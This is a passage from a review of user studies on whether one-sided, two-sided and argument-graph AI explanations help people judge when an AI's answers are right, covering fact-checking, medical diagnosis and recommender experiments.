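The one-sided explanation works better than the two-sided one once the AI is right more than about 64% of the time. Accepting every answer works better than using the two-sided explanation once the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. These figures aren't forecasts, because people would probably accept more answers from a system they knew to be reliable, but the benefit of two-sided text does depend on how often the AI is wrong.

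Whether two-sided explanations help also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a system gave 1,000 answers and 90% were right, then at the rates in the experiment, people with two-sided explanations would accept 11 fewer wrong answers than people with one-sided explanations, but they would reject 57 more right ones. That trade-off is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than about five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A hospital might well accept it for drug doses, but few people would for film recommendations.

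### Comparing reasons with evidence

The participants in the exam experiment couldn't usefully consult a source, but people checking a factual claim often can, which gives them a stronger alternative to two-sided explanations. Si, Goyal and colleagues compared the two in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024). People who read a language model's explanation of whether a claim was true worked faster than people who read retrieved passages and were about as accurate, but they tended to believe the model when it was wrong. Explaining both why the claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this tendency, but didn't do significantly better than the retrieved passages.

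In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with a language model's verdict, the model's certainty as a percentage, and two documents of evidence that participants could open. Participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. One group saw no further explanation, another saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons for the model's certainty or uncertainty.

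The explanation of uncertainty comes closest to being two-sided, because it lists both the parts of the documents that agree with the claim and the parts that conflict with it.

| Explanation | Used the verdict when right | Used the verdict when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 |

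People discriminated well in all three groups, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. The uncertainty explanations had the best results, but only by about two points. Participants still rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than a restatement of the verdict and its certainty.

Participants said they used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source. The AI's explanation came second, at 51.8%. In the group without explanations, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Explanations therefore seem to replace some reading of the evidence. That saves time if the explanation is sound, but gives readers fewer chances to notice when it isn't.

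Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence let people evaluate the AI successfully. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because every group had the evidence. A group without documents might have judged the AI just as well by using the model's certainty or common sense. Choosing "Do more research" is also easier than rejecting a verdict, because it doesn't commit the participant to anything.

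One of the uncertainty explanations illustrates a risk of listing reasons on both sides. The claim was that a windmill can never produce as much energy as was used to build it. One document had a headline denying that a professor had ever said so. The explanation listed the headline as evidence against the claim, then listed a few words from the same headline as evidence for it, because they resembled the claim's wording. This may correctly describe what made the model less certain, but it gives no reason to believe the claim. One participant called some of the AI's output "very contradictory and confused", which seems fair in this case.

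### Explanations made with argumentation methods

Researchers have also tested explanations that use argumentation more directly, though mostly by asking people what they thought of them.

In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians to rate arguments that a program had generated from templates. The ten cases were real patients who had briefly lost consciousness and been diagnosed with an epileptic seizure, a faint, or a psychogenic seizure, which resembles epilepsy but has a psychological cause. One kind of argument named two features that supported the diagnosis, another described what would have led to a different diagnosis, and a third gave reasons to exclude the alternatives.

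The physicians found the simple supporting arguments the clearest and most plausible. They rated the exclusion arguments lower, although they often excluded other diagnoses in the explanations they wrote themselves. They mostly wouldn't have used any of the three kinds to explain a case to a colleague. In interviews, they said they had no information about how reliable the predictions and explanations were. They also disliked getting the same kinds of argument for every case, however simple or ambiguous.

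The study measured only how much the physicians liked the explanations. They had made their own diagnoses before seeing any argument, and all of them were right in eight of the ten cases, so an explanation had little opportunity to improve their judgment. None of the templates gave a reason against the system's diagnosis, so the arguments weren't two-sided in the way those in the exam experiment were.

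The evidence for a method that represents a trained model as a set of conflicting arguments also comes from ratings. People who used this representation rated it about as explainable as another group rated decision trees, which many researchers consider easy to understand. These ratings suggest that the arguments are readable, but they don't show whether either group could recognize a wrong prediction.

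In *Argumentation-Based Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Naveed, Donkers and Ziegler showed 60 students a mock-up of a website that recommended digital cameras. A third read only that other users had rated the cameras highly. Another third read positive statements about how the cameras matched their preferences, and the rest read both positive and negative statements, along with information from reviews.

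Students who saw the two-sided version were more satisfied than those who saw only the ratings, thought they had more of the information they needed, and were more inclined to use the system. In the main analysis, the two-sided version had no significant advantage over the purely positive one. It also contained more information than the other versions, so the negative statements may not have caused its advantage over the ratings alone.

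Naveed and colleagues report that the benefit was limited to people who decide intuitively. This finding rests on very little data. The analysis divided the 60 students into 35 groups by their exact scores on a questionnaire about thinking styles, so most groups can have contained only one or two people. The students had to find the camera that best met a list of requirements, so the researchers could have checked whether the negative statements helped them choose well, but the reported outcomes are all ratings and intentions.

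The study that comes closest to testing a scored argument graph used ArgTrust, a program that weighs arguments by how much the user trusts their sources. Salvit, Li and colleagues describe a training exercise in *Employing Argumentation to Support Human Decision Making* in which a person has to meet their grandparents at the airport. A co-worker says the trains are delayed, but a friend who lives near the line has just travelled without trouble. The user sets how much to trust each person, and the program redraws the graph and calculates a probability for each conclusion.

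In the study itself, 22 people read a longer scenario, decided what to do, and then reconsidered the decision with the program's help. This procedure can record whether people change their minds and what they think of the program, but rereading the scenario might change some minds even without the program. One scenario also can't measure discrimination, which requires some cases where the system is right and some where it is wrong.

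| Study | Liking | Following | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Irons and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warren and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liedeker and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Naveed and colleagues | Yes | Intentions only | No |
| Salvit and colleagues | Yes | Changes of decision | No |

The studies that measured whether people could tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones used ordinary text, not argumentation methods. Feustel and colleagues came closest to combining the two by including a model trained on reversed labels, but the main effect they reported was on whether people followed the AI.

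### Whether people read the explanation

A two-sided explanation can't help someone who skips it, as Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* Their participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The explanations used coloured highlights, a bar chart or text to show how important each feature was.

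To check whether participants were paying attention, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation telling them to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% failed this one. Some may have read the odd instruction and ignored it, but participants also spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 44.8% of cases.

Participants seem to have stopped once they found the information they needed. When the AI agreed with their first answer, they took about half as long to make the final decision as when it disagreed. In the case with the hidden instruction, the AI had agreed with every participant's first answer. If an explanation puts its objections after a paragraph of support, readers who share the AI's mistake may therefore stop before reaching the objections.

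The 283 people in the analysis were right 65.5% of the time on their own and 72.3% of the time after seeing the AI's suggestion. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%, so people would have done at least as well by copying it every time. This makes it hard to tell whether the explanations helped them judge the suggestions or they just followed a system that was better at the task than they were.

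### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller, whose survey had brought research on human explanation to the field, later proposed a more radical approach called evaluative AI. The system presents the evidence for and against each option and leaves the decision to the person, rather than recommending an answer and then defending it.

For a patient who has lost consciousness, such a system would list the reasons for and against each of three diagnoses (epileptic seizure, faint and psychogenic seizure). A two-sided explanation of only one answer might raise doubts about epilepsy without showing the physician which of the other two diagnoses is more likely.

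The main argument for the proposal is that people can't follow a recommendation they haven't seen, so they have to engage with the evidence. Irons and colleagues found that participants accepted far fewer wrong answers when shown retrieved paragraphs than when shown an explanation that took a position. They give a similar explanation for their results, drawing on research in other fields which found that automating the search for information usually helps people, while automating the decision makes them worse at noticing errors.

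Early trials for the fact-checking study point in the same direction. Warren and colleagues first asked people to decide whether each claim was true, with no time limit. People often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study how people used the AI, so they changed the question and added a time limit. Someone testing Miller's idea might have considered the original behaviour a success.

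The proposal also has drawbacks. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, the AI was about eight percentage points more accurate than people on their own. If the system had withheld its suggestion, the evidence alone would have had to raise people's accuracy by that much to match the AI's. Reading evidence for every option also takes longer, and many participants in that study barely read an explanation of one option. Some of the physicians wanted more information, while others worried about having too much to process.

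Neither the exam experiment nor the comparison of articles, paragraphs and explanations tests Miller's proposal, because participants in both saw the AI's answer. A proper test would give two groups the same arguments and show the AI's answer to only one of them.

An argument graph can be shown with or without a recommendation. If the loan officer sees that the prediction of repayment has a strength of 0.75, that number is a recommendation. The officer could instead see the arguments and edges without that number, reach a decision, and only then compare it with the system's score.

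### Testing the graph itself

None of these experiments tests whether a scored argument graph helps people tell right answers from wrong ones better than the same arguments in plain text. Such a comparison matters because plain text is much easier to produce. It needs one prompt, while a graph needs labelled edges, base scores and a scoring rule, each of which can introduce errors.

Text can also express much of what a graph shows. From "The applicant has missed payments, but these may have been a bank error," the officer can see that the second point answers the first. The graph adds a picture of how the arguments are connected and a number for how much each one counts. It is an open question whether either addition helps. The picture might help people notice that an objection has been answered, but they might just follow the numbers without weighing the arguments themselves.

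An experiment could separate these effects by comparing four groups, all judging the same mix of right and wrong AI answers. The first group would see only the answers. The others would also see arguments for and against each answer, presented to the second group as text, to the third as a graph without numbers, and to the fourth as the same graph with numerical strengths. The last three groups would see identical arguments, so any difference between them would have to come from the presentation.

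People in such an experiment should also do better than the scoring rule. ArgLLMs that started from a neutral claim score reached an average accuracy of 67% on claims about common misconceptions. A reader who accepted every claim with a strength above 0.5 would therefore be right 67% of the time without considering any arguments. If people who saw the full graph also scored 67%, the graph would not have helped them judge the verdict, since they could have done as well by copying it.
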